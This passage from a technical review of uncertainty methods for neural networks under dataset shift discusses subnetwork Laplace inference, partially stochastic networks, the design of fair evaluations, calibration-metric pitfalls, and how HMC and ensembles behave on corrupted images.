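| Deep ensemble | 0.01 | 0.28 | 1.36 | 6.39 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 31% |
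| Subnetwork, random choice | 0.01 | 0.36 | 1.60 | 6.46 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 35% |
| Subnetwork, by variance | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.09 | 3.35 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 36% |

From 45 degrees on, subnetwork inference had a much better NLL than the other methods in the table, although it had the highest error at 45 degrees. VOGN, a variational method, had an even better NLL at larger angles. Subnetwork inference improved NLL by lowering confidence, but this made it underconfident on upright digits, and at 30 degrees its NLL was still worse than the plain network's. At 90 degrees, every method had a worse NLL than the 2.30 that results from giving all ten digits equal probability.

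The second table compares clean CIFAR-10 images with the strongest of five levels of corruption, averaged over 16 kinds.

| Method | Error, clean | Error, level 5 | NLL, clean | NLL, level 5 | ECE, clean | ECE, level 5 | Brier, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 8% | 40% | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| MC dropout | 8% | 40% | 0.37 | 2.71 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 9% | 41% | 0.50 | 3.20 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
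| SWAG | 11% | 36% | 0.48 | 2.31 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Deep ensemble | 6% | 37% | 0.21 | 1.88 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Subnetwork, random choice | 8% | 40% | 0.43 | 2.82 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Subnetwork, by variance | 9% | 41% | 0.27 | 1.47 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

Subnetwork inference halved the plain network's NLL and ECE at corruption level 5 without making it more accurate. It had the best NLL from level 2 upwards, but the ensemble was ahead on clean images and practically tied with it at level 1 (0.50 against 0.51). Daxberger and colleagues nevertheless say that subnetwork inference had the best likelihood at every level of corruption. The ensemble had the better Brier score throughout, and its ECE under corruption was never more than 0.01 worse. Subnetwork inference seems to have achieved its lower NLL by making fewer of the extremely confident mistakes that NLL penalises most.

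The covariance matrix takes up as much memory as about 160 extra networks, which could be used for a larger ensemble instead. However, in tests of ensembles of up to 55 networks, performance stopped improving at around 15, and the ensembles still had worse NLL than subnetwork inference at large rotations and strong corruptions. Subnetwork inference did not have the same advantage in detecting unfamiliar data. With CIFAR-10 as the source data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, it did no better than most of the other methods, while the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.91.

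Daxberger and colleagues tuned the prior precision $\lambda$ on validation data. It sets the overall size of the variance, so tuning it has some of the same effect as tuning a temperature, but they report no temperature-scaled results for a plain network or an ensemble. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tuning. Tuning may also explain some of the large gap between choosing weights by variance and choosing them at random, if they didn't tune $\lambda$ separately for the random subset.

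### How little randomness a network needs

Daxberger and colleagues regard uncertainty in a subset of the weights as a less compute-intensive approximation to uncertainty in all of them. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that full randomness isn't worth approximating. They prove that a wide enough network with $n$ outputs needs only $n$ random biases to represent practically any continuous distribution of outcomes.

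The proof combines two known results. First, a function of the input and some independent noise can produce any distribution of outcomes. If half the patients with a given scan recover in 2 days and half in 10, the function returns 2 when the noise is negative and 10 when it is positive. Second, a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. A random bias in an early layer supplies the noise, and the fixed weights after it approximate the function. If only the last layer is random, no later layers can reshape the noise, so in regression, normally distributed weights there can only give a normally distributed output, which has a single peak.

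Linhard and Filippone (2026), in *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity*, tested this on a target with two peaks, measuring the distance between the predicted and true distributions. Making one bias in the first layer random gave a distance of 0.074. Randomness in the output layer gave about 0.5 or more, and no randomness gave 0.686. Making every weight random with a fixed spread was far worse, at 5.4, because no units were left to pass on the input without added noise.

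The theorem supports only weak conclusions about shifted data. It shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them. It also concerns the spread of outcomes for a given input, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A network could represent that spread perfectly and still make a confident prediction for a scan unlike any in its training set. For classification, the theorem adds little because an ordinary network already outputs probabilities.

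Second, Sharma and colleagues argue that nobody gets the full posterior in practice. They examined samples from an earlier project that had used 512 specialised processors and a very accurate sampling method. The project's three independent runs all predicted the same class for 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but for less than 60% under some corruptions. Resampled versions of a single run agreed on more than 94%. Each run had therefore probably explored only part of the posterior, which affected predictions most on shifted images.

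Their experiments support partial randomness more directly:

- On tabular data with the middle range of one feature left out of training, making more weights random first improved the likelihood and then worsened it.
- With the Laplace approximation, a network with random input and output layers had a slightly better NLL on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 than one with every layer random, and 900 times fewer random weights. It also beat Daxberger and colleagues' subset, although that subset had a full covariance matrix and the two layers had only a simplified one.
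- With variational inference on clean CIFAR-10, making every layer random lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 94.7% and worsened NLL from 0.187 to 0.214. With only the last block and output layer random, accuracy stayed at 95.6% and NLL improved to 0.168.

The best layers to make random differed between inference methods, as they had between detectors in Müller and colleagues' tests of dropout. Later projects mostly choose whole layers too. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) uses this approach to decide which molecules and materials to measure next, and *Utilising Gradient-Based Proposals Within Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2025) cites earlier evidence for choosing the first layer.

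### What the fixed weights leave out

Fixing a weight at a single value removes its contribution to the uncertainty. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, prove that with the same prior, a Laplace approximation over any subset of the weights underestimates the average predictive variance of the full approximation, and that the shortfall shrinks as the subset grows. Daxberger and colleagues partly compensate by widening the prior, multiplying its precision by the share of weights chosen. When that share is 0.38%, the prior variance becomes about 260 times larger.

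Raha and colleagues also prove that, under fairly strong assumptions about the gradients, choosing the weights with the highest diagonal Laplace variance is the worst possible rule. Suppose there are 100 training examples, a noise variance of 1 and a prior precision of 1. Weight A has an average squared gradient of 1, and weight B has one of 0.0001. Their variances are $1/101=0.0099$ and $1/1.01=0.99$, so the rule picks B. But a weight contributes its variance times its squared gradient to the prediction's variance, which is 0.0099 for A and only 0.0001 for B, so this is a milder form of the problem with dead units.

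Raha and colleagues recommend choosing the weights with the largest average squared gradients. In a simulated task where the network had to discover rare high rewards, using this rule to choose 500 weights earned 8,212 units less reward than ideal choices would have. The shortfall was 33,796 with the diagonal rule and 43,299 for a network without uncertainty. They did not test the SWAG rule that Daxberger and colleagues used for images.

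They also did not test shifted data, where the gradient rule could choose the wrong weights. Weight B might come from a unit that is active only on images from another scanner. If its gradient on such an image is 1, it contributes 0.99 to the variance, a hundred times as much as A, but a rule based on source gradients would have held it constant. The rule doesn't need labels, however, so a hospital could compute the gradients on its own unlabelled scans.

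Faller and Martin question whether single weights are the right thing to choose. They instead use a small number of directions, each of which can change all the weights together, and pick those that contribute most to the predictive variance. On CIFAR-10 images with impulse noise, 200 directions reduced a plain network's NLL from 1.861 to 1.660 and its ECE from 0.233 to 0.203, while 200 single weights chosen by SWAG reduced them to 1.831 and 0.229. Daxberger and colleagues had reported good results with subsets almost as small. The results may differ because they widened the prior and Faller and Martin did not. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use similar directions in models that learn from human preferences, and report calibration at least as good as that of four other Bayesian methods.

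Linhard and Filippone choose which weights are random during training. They give each weight its own prior standard deviation and use a penalty to push many of these to zero, while requiring the network's random functions to resemble those of a Gaussian process. On eight tabular datasets, about half the weights became fixed, and the network did about as well as a fully random one. A randomly selected subset of the same size did equally well. Daxberger and colleagues' method had the worst average rank on all six measures, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the target with two peaks, shuffling the learned standard deviations within a layer made no difference, but shuffling them across layers increased the distance from the true distribution up to a hundredfold.

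## Designing a fair test on shifted data

Researchers have tried many of these methods on shifted data, but often without the comparison that would explain the result. Daxberger and colleagues left out temperature scaling, Müller and colleagues compared random methods only with one another, and GFlowOut's largest lead was over a baseline that was probably badly tuned. A fair test of a stochastic method has these steps:

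1. Choose the source data, the target data and the measures before training anything.
2. Use only source data to choose the drop rate, the random layers, the number of passes and every other setting.
3. Train each network from several random seeds.
4. Compare the stochastic average with four controls: the same network run once without noise, that network with a temperature fitted on held-out source data, a deep ensemble, and a larger single network of equal cost.
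5. Run every method on the same target images and compare the results image by image.
6. Check whether the target result is better than the source result would predict.

### Keeping the target data unseen

Pretraining can expose a network to the target data without anyone noticing. CINIC-10, a common target for networks trained on CIFAR-10, contains downsized photographs from ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may have seen many of them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization requires an unseen target but does not address pretrained weights. The safest design uses the same pretraining data for a method and all its controls.

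Tuning on the target data is a more common problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They compared methods designed for shifted data with ordinary training on seven image datasets, under equal conditions, and found that ordinary training did as well as the best of them when run carefully. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from this work that most earlier reported gains came from inconsistent test procedures.

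Tuning on the target data can inflate measured accuracy. As a rough example, suppose 20 combinations of drop rate and placement all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 2,000 target images, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If these errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 1.7 points above its true accuracy. The real bias is smaller because all 20 are tested on the same images, but it favours whichever method has more settings to try.

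### What the controls rule out

The control without noise should use the same trained weights as the stochastic model. Dropout changes what a network learns, so comparing MC dropout with a network trained without dropout would mix the effect of dropout during training with the effect of averaging predictions at test time.

A single random pass is a poor control because the average of several passes is bound to look better. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that averaging predictions improves on their average Brier score by exactly their variance. Suppose two passes give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The averaged prediction of 0.7 scores 0.18, which is better by 0.08, the variance summed over the two classes. The improvement equals the variance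 on any data, shifted or not.

Comparing the method with temperature scaling tests whether it does more than lower confidence overall. The stochastic average should also get its own fitted temperature, or the comparison may favour whichever method started closer to the right level of confidence. Comparing the method with a deep ensemble tests whether disagreement among sub-networks that share weights is as useful as disagreement among networks trained separately.

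Comparing against the larger network tests whether the same compute would be better used to run a larger model. Doubling the number of channels in a convolutional network roughly quadruples its computation, so 20 passes take about as much computation as one pass through a network 4.5 times as wide. But that wider network would take much longer to train, so the comparison has to specify whether it matches prediction compute, training compute or memory.

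This control can change the conclusion. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network. Both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 were also largely on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

Higher disagreement on the target data is also weak evidence by itself that a method helps. Abe and colleagues found that the networks in their ensembles disagreed more on shifted images, but traced this to each network being less certain on those images. Among images on which the networks were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was nearly the same for source and target data. To show a benefit, a disagreement score therefore has to find errors that the ordinary network's confidence misses.

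### Source accuracy often predicts target accuracy

A method can beat all its controls on the target simply because it is a better classifier everywhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared source and target accuracy for thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. They converted accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function, $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On many pairs of datasets, the models then fell close to a straight line:

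$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}).$$

The linear fit, measured by $R^2$ (where 1 is perfect), was 0.995 from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 with artificial fog and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the settings, training for longer or adding source data moved models along the line but not off it.

Suppose the line has $a=0$ and $b=0.7$. It then predicts a target accuracy of 81.5% for a source accuracy of 90%, and 87.5% for 95%. A method that raises source accuracy from 90% to 95% should therefore gain six points on the target even if it handles the shift no better. If it reached 88.5%, only the one point above the line would count as what Abe and colleagues call effective robustness. They found no effective robustness for deep ensembles, whether they measured accuracy, NLL or Brier score, and none for MC dropout.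 Fitting the line requires ordinary networks with a range of source accuracies, so it helps to train the plain control in several sizes.

The linear relationship between source accuracy and shifted accuracy does not hold on every dataset. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% source accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The variation remained large even when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model. In such cases, source accuracy barely predicts shifted accuracy, and a result from one seed is nearly worthless. The linear fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 with ordinary Gaussian noise ($R^2=0.44$), but $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

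*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a check that needs no target labels. It found that when networks' accuracies on source and target data have a strong linear trend, the rates at which pairs of networks agree on the two datasets follow the same line, and that when the accuracy trend is weak, the agreement trend is weak too. A hospital could therefore use unlabelled scans to judge whether source accuracy is likely to be informative about target accuracy.

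### Why the trend can be linear

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, prove a linear relation in a simplified network. Its first layer has random, fixed weights that turn each input into $n$ features, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. The inputs are normally distributed, and the correct output is a linear function of the input, with noise added in training. The shift changes how much the inputs vary in each direction, but not the function.

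If there are $k$ training examples, more features than examples and no weight penalty, their formula for the expected squared error has the form

$$E=A+B\,\frac{k}{n-k}.$$

$A$ and $B$ differ between source $S$ and target $T$, but the fraction is the same for both. Eliminating it gives a straight line:

$$E_T=\Big(A_T-\frac{B_T}{B_S}A_S\Big)+\frac{B_T}{B_S}\,E_S.$$

For example, suppose that with $n$ features and $k$ examples, the source error is $E_S=0.10+0.05\,k/(n-k)$ and the target error is $E_T=0.25+0.10\,k/(n-k)$. With twice as many features as examples, $k/(n-k)$ is 1 and the errors are 0.15 and 0.35. With eleven times as many, it is 0.1 and the errors are 0.105 and 0.26. Both pairs lie on the line $E_T=0.05+2E_S$.

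The fraction comes from the part of the error caused by chance in the training data and random features. Extra width reduces this part on both datasets, so a better target result doesn't require any special ability to handle shift. The slope is at least 1 when a shift moves variation into directions in which the training inputs varied little and leaves the overall scale unchanged.

The proof is only a possible explanation for the results of Miller and colleagues, because it covers squared error and changes in width, while they studied accuracy and many kinds of change. Tripuraneni and colleagues also found that the relation is far from linear when there are fewer features than examples.

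### Network size under shift

In the same simplified network, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that extra features do not increase the error and that they narrow the gap between easier and harder shifts, if the overall scale of the inputs stays the same. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion when the correct output is a non-linear function. With more training examples, the source error approaches the best possible value, while the target error stays above it by a constant amount. Part of this excess is proportional to the number of input dimensions divided by the number of features, so a wider network reduces it. An ensemble also reduces the excess, but it helps less as its member networks get wider.

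They assume that the shift adds a random change to each input, independent of the original input and the label noise, and leaves the relation between input and output unchanged. They also assume "benign overfitting", meaning that the inputs vary in so many minor directions that fitting noise in the training labels does little harm on source data.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that fitting the training data exactly can be harmful. Their inputs contain a core feature with a fixed relation to the label and a spurious feature whose relation to the label varies between environments, such as hospitals. The training data come from two environments and have more dimensions than examples. For suitable strengths of the two features, any linear classifier that fits every training example with some margin has, with 99% probability, an error of at least 50% in the worst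 environment.

A two-stage method can find a good classifier in this setting. It first fits one classifier per environment, using half of that environment's data. It then uses the other half of the data to choose two numbers for combining the classifiers, while requiring that positive cases get similar scores in both environments.

Wald and colleagues also tested Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A penalty meant to equalise the share of missed positives across backgrounds stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit the training data exactly. In a version of the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap between backgrounds by an average of 20%, regardless of model size.

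These theorems are compatible because they concern different shifts. Hao and colleagues assume a disturbance unrelated to the label, which is closer to blur or sensor noise. Wald and colleagues assume a misleading feature, such as the catheters that Zhang and colleagues suspected their X-ray network of using as a shortcut. A test should include both kinds of shift, vary the network's size and report its training accuracy. Dropout makes exact fitting harder, so it might help with misleading features even without repeated passes. The control without noise would show whether it does.

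### How ECE can mislead

ECE compares averages within groups of predictions, so opposite errors can cancel. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024), half the predictions in a group are 0.35 and half are 0.65, but the true probability is always 0.5. The ECE is zero, although every prediction is off by 0.15. Splitting the group at 0.5 would reveal the error. A low overall ECE can also hide poor calibration on one class. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that calibration error was substantially higher for positive cases of clinical conditions than for negative ones, whatever the number of groups.

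Using more groups reduces cancellation between positive and negative errors but adds noise. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out this trade-off for models that predict a continuous quantity. In one example, the true calibration error is 0.127, but it alternates between positive and negative over 50 cycles. By Kipnis's formula, 50 groups would show no error and 100 would show 0.081, before any sampling noise. With 5,000 test cases, a reliable test can use at most 303 groups.

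Noise raises the measured ECE because gaps between confidence and accuracy count as positive in either direction. If a perfectly calibrated network made 2,000 predictions, split evenly into 15 groups with about 80% accuracy in each, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.028. Using 100 groups would raise this to about 0.07, while keeping 15 groups but making 20,000 predictions would lower it to about 0.009. Calibration can therefore appear to worsen under shift just because the target dataset is smaller. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that grouped estimates often need a correction for bias.

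ECE can also improve while the predictions get worse. Suppose a two-class network is 80% accurate and always 90% confident, and adding noise makes it 75% accurate and 77% confident. ECE improves from 0.10 to 0.02, but NLL worsens from 0.545 to 0.563 and the Brier score from 0.340 to 0.376.

Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) found in *How Flawed Is ECE?* that, for pretrained image classifiers, ECE closely tracked a smoothed version that avoids its abrupt jumps. This gives some reason to keep reporting ECE alongside NLL and the Brier score, using the same groups and number of images for every method. NLL needs care too, because a single mislabelled example can have a large effect on it, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). Abe and colleagues found that source ECE barely predicts target ECE, so a good source ECE is little reassurance.

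### Sampling error and paired comparisons

With 2,000 target images and 80% accuracy, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{2000}}=0.009,$$

or 0.9 percentage points. If researchers measure two methods on separate samples of this size, the difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a one-point gain proves little. Each method would need 12,800 images for a one-point gain to equal two standard errors.

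Running both methods on the same images is more sensitive because an unusually hard sample lowers both accuracies. The difference then depends only on the images that exactly one method gets right. If the new method alone is right on $b$ of $N$ images and the old one alone on $c$, then

$$\text{gain}=\frac{b-c}{N},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}.$$

With $b=60$, $c=40$ and 2,000 images, the gain is one point, with a standard error of 0.5 points. With $b=210$ and $c=190$, the gain is the same but the standard error is 1.0 points. Pairing helps most when the methods usually agree, as a network and its dropout average probably do. For NLL and the Brier score, one can calculate the standard error of the mean per-image difference. ECE is not an average over images, so estimating the standard error of its difference requires repeatedly resampling the images and recalculating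 both methods' scores.

These formulas assume independent images. Patches from one tissue slide resemble each other, so 2,000 patches from 20 patients contain much less information than one patch from each of 2,000 patients. Resampling whole patients accounts for this.

Pairing also doesn't account for the randomness of training. Suppose five seeds give gains of 1.2, 0.9, −0.3, 2.0 and 0.2 points. The mean is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.4, and adding target images would not remove the differences between seeds. If all the images come from one hospital, even a precise result doesn't show that the gain would recur at another.

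### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The researchers chose the drop rate or temperature on the target data | The result is too optimistic |
| The only baseline is a single random pass | Averaging alone may explain the better Brier score |
| The gain disappears after temperature scaling | The method mainly changes overall confidence |
| A larger network of equal cost does as well | The gain comes from extra compute |
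| The target gain matches the source–target line | The method is better everywhere, with no special benefit under shift |
| ECE improves but NLL and Brier score worsen | The confidence is better matched to less useful predictions |
| The ranking of methods changes with the number of ECE groups | The difference in calibration is too small or noisy to trust |
| The gain is below two paired standard errors or changes sign between seeds | Chance could explain it |

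## Results on corrupted images

Tests on artificially corrupted images give some of the most detailed comparisons of dropout, temperature scaling and deep ensembles on shifted data. They also show that approximating the posterior more accurately can make predictions on corrupted images worse, which is a problem for the Bayesian justification of these methods.

### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths to make 80 altered versions of each test set. They averaged 128 forward passes for MC dropout and used ten networks in the deep ensemble. They fitted the temperature for temperature scaling on clean held-out images. Later tests of subnetwork inference and GFlowOut used similar corruptions.

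The table gives each method's median over the 80 versions. It also gives the upper quartile of ECE, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile | CIFAR-10 Brier, median | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet Brier, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
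| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew stronger. The ensembles remained the most accurate and had the best Brier scores on both datasets. Their advantage in calibration was largest under strong corruption, where a temperature that worked well for clean images no longer did.

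The results for MC dropout are more mixed. On CIFAR-10 its median ECE was slightly better than the ensemble's, but its upper quartile was 0.174, hardly better than the 0.180 from temperature scaling. On ImageNet it was better calibrated than the plain network but had a worse Brier score and a worse median NLL (3.05 against 2.91). Its probabilities separated the classes less well, probably because dropout made the network less accurate.

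The placement of dropout mattered again. On CIFAR-10, applying dropout only before the last layer gave almost the same results as using no dropout. On ImageNet, it gave a better Brier score but a worse ECE than applying dropout throughout the network.

The benchmark omits two of the controls that would explain dropout's results: the dropout-trained network run once without noise, and MC dropout with its own fitted temperature. Ovadia and colleagues did test whether the ensemble's advantage came from its size, by doubling the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks. The wider networks were no better under medium or strong corruption, but they used only about four times the computation of the originals, compared with ten times for the ensemble.

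Most of the ensemble's gain came from its first five networks, and dropout also improved little beyond about five passes. The ranking was different on handwritten digits, where a variational method that learned a distribution for each weight had the lowest accuracy on clean images but the best Brier score under strong shifts. The researchers could not get this method to work well on ImageNet, so results on digits are a poor guide to results on photographs.

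In a further test on advertising data, they replaced categories at random to imitate changes over time. Temperature scaling then raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. As with the chest X-rays of Zhang and colleagues, a temperature fitted on source data worsened calibration on the target data.

### Sampling the posterior almost exactly

One might expect MC dropout to do better if it approximated the posterior more closely. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tested what a much better approximation achieves. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the current weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape. Low ground corresponds to weight settings with a high posterior probability. The method works as follows:

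1. Give the particle a push of random strength and direction.
2. Simulate its movement in many small steps, computing the slope of the landscape from the whole training set at each step.
3. Accept the end point as the next sample or stay at the old one, with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation.
4. Repeat, and discard the early samples, which still depend on the starting point.

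With enough time, the samples follow the true posterior, but this takes an enormous amount of computation. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 steps, and 720 samples required as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Izmailov and colleagues intended the result as a reference, not as a practical method.

The samples are imperfect, as separate runs ended in different regions of weight space. The runs' predictions mostly agreed on clean test images, but Sharma and colleagues found that they disagreed much more on corrupted images, so the approximation is probably weaker there.

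The next table compares HMC with methods that need less computation. The corrupted results are averages over all kinds and strengths of corruption. Langevin dynamics samples by adding noise to ordinary training steps. The cyclical version adds momentum and repeatedly raises and lowers the step size. Agreement is the share of corrupted images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC. For HMC itself, it is the agreement between one run and the other two.

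| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one run | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Variational, independent weights | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Langevin dynamics, cyclical | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

HMC was six points more accurate than a single network on clean images, but lost the whole advantage on corrupted ones. This is an exception to the usual pattern, in which accuracy on the source data predicts accuracy on the target data well. The cyclical sampler matched HMC's predictions more often than plain Langevin dynamics did, and it was less accurate than Langevin dynamics on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that doing well on corrupted images may be a sign that an approximate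 Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

HMC was better than the ensemble at separating CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers by confidence, with an AUROC of 0.881 compared with 0.853. On corrupted images, its calibration was better than other methods' in some cases and worse in others.

Their first explanation was that each HMC sample fits the data less well than an ordinary trained network, and that averaging makes up for this on clean data but not on noisy data. They tested this on handwritten digits with a small network and strong noise. Ordinary training gave nearly 60% accuracy, and a single HMC sample gave about 20%. The gap closed when they sampled from a "cold" posterior, which is the posterior raised to the power $1/T$ with a temperature $T$ below 1. (This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, not on the network's outputs.) At $T=0.01$, a weight setting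 that was 10% more probable than another becomes about 14,000 times more probable, so the samples stay close to the best settings.

### The pixel that is always black

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced much of the problem to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are black in every training image, with a value of zero. Call the weight on such a pixel $w$ and all the other weights $v$. The network multiplies $w$ by zero for every training image, so the likelihood depends only on $v$. If the prior treats $w$ and $v$ as independent, then

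$$p(w,v\mid D)\ \propto\ p(w)\,p(v)\,p(D\mid v),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p(w\mid D)=p(w).$$

The posterior for $w$ stays equal to the prior, however many images the network is trained on. Each sample therefore contains a random value of $w$ drawn from that prior, which does not harm predictions until noise makes the pixel nonzero.

Suppose the prior standard deviation is 0.1 and 100 such pixels change from 0 to 1. They then add a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$ to the input of each unit in the next layer. Averaging over samples doesn't remove the effect, because a typical unit passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. If the unit's input would otherwise be 0, its average output rises from 0 to 0.40.

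In ordinary training, the data have no effect on $w$ either, so weight decay pulls it to zero and the pixel doesn't affect the network's output. Even without weight decay, $w$ stays at its starting value, which is usually small.

The argument also applies to inputs that vary together in a fixed linear relation. If every training input satisfies $\sum_j c_jx_j=c_0$ for some constants, one combination of the first-layer weights and bias keeps its prior distribution. In the classifier with the constant scanner setting $x_2=1$, that combination is $w-b$, and weight decay would select $(0,0)$ from the three equally good settings.

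In that example, disagreement between the settings was a useful warning that the new patient was unusual, but with the black pixels, the same kind of disagreement severely reduces accuracy on digits that a person could still read. Whether disagreement helps depends on whether the new variation matters for the label, which the training data can't show.

In linear regression, averaging over the posterior avoids this conflict because the random contributions cancel in the mean prediction and only increase its uncertainty. In a neural network, they also change the mean prediction.

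### Evidence for the explanation

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues added noise to images of digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. HMC's accuracy fell sharply, while the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network was almost unaffected. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied most.

The kinds of corruption that did the most damage also fit this explanation. Noise breaks fixed relations between neighbouring pixels, and it badly reduced HMC's accuracy. Shifting the whole digit sideways preserves the relations within the small patches that a convolutional filter processes, and HMC performed well on shifted digits. On the most strongly pixelated CIFAR-10 images, HMC's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for ordinary training.

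The researchers also tested a variational method that gives each weight its own independent normal distribution. These are the results for a small fully connected network on handwritten digits:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Variational, independent weights | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
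| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The variational method's crude approximation, which gives each weight an independent distribution, protects it. If two pixels are always equal, only the sum of their weights affects the output. The true posterior is narrower than the prior for the sum but just as wide for the difference. Independent distributions can narrow the sum only by narrowing both weights, which also narrows the difference. The method loses this protection when a single pixel is always black, because an independent distribution over that pixel's weight can match the prior exactly.

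By the same reasoning, HMC should do badly when there are few training images, because fewer images leave more combinations of weights undetermined. With 50 training images of digits, its accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. With 1,000, the two accuracies were practically equal.

### Priors that follow the training inputs

A cold posterior reduces the problem because it narrows the prior as well as the likelihood. At $T=0.01$, the standard deviation of an undetermined weight falls to a tenth of its value at $T=1$. In tests by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, cold posteriors helped with some kinds of noise, but they did worse on digits with changed brightness or stripes and gave no significant improvement on average.

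Their own remedy, the EmpCov prior, acts only on the first layer. It gives the weights there the distribution

$$\mathcal N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Directions in which the inputs vary a lot get a broad prior, and directions in which they never vary get a variance of only $\epsilon$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, the weight on a pixel with variance 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the weight on a pixel that is always black has one of 0.01. The 100 lit pixels would then add an amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1.

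For a convolutional network on noisy digits, the new prior raised HMC's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. On CIFAR-10, the prior made HMC competitive with deep ensembles in accuracy, and HMC with this prior was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched them in likelihood and ECE. On images with altered contrast, HMC still did worse than ordinary training.

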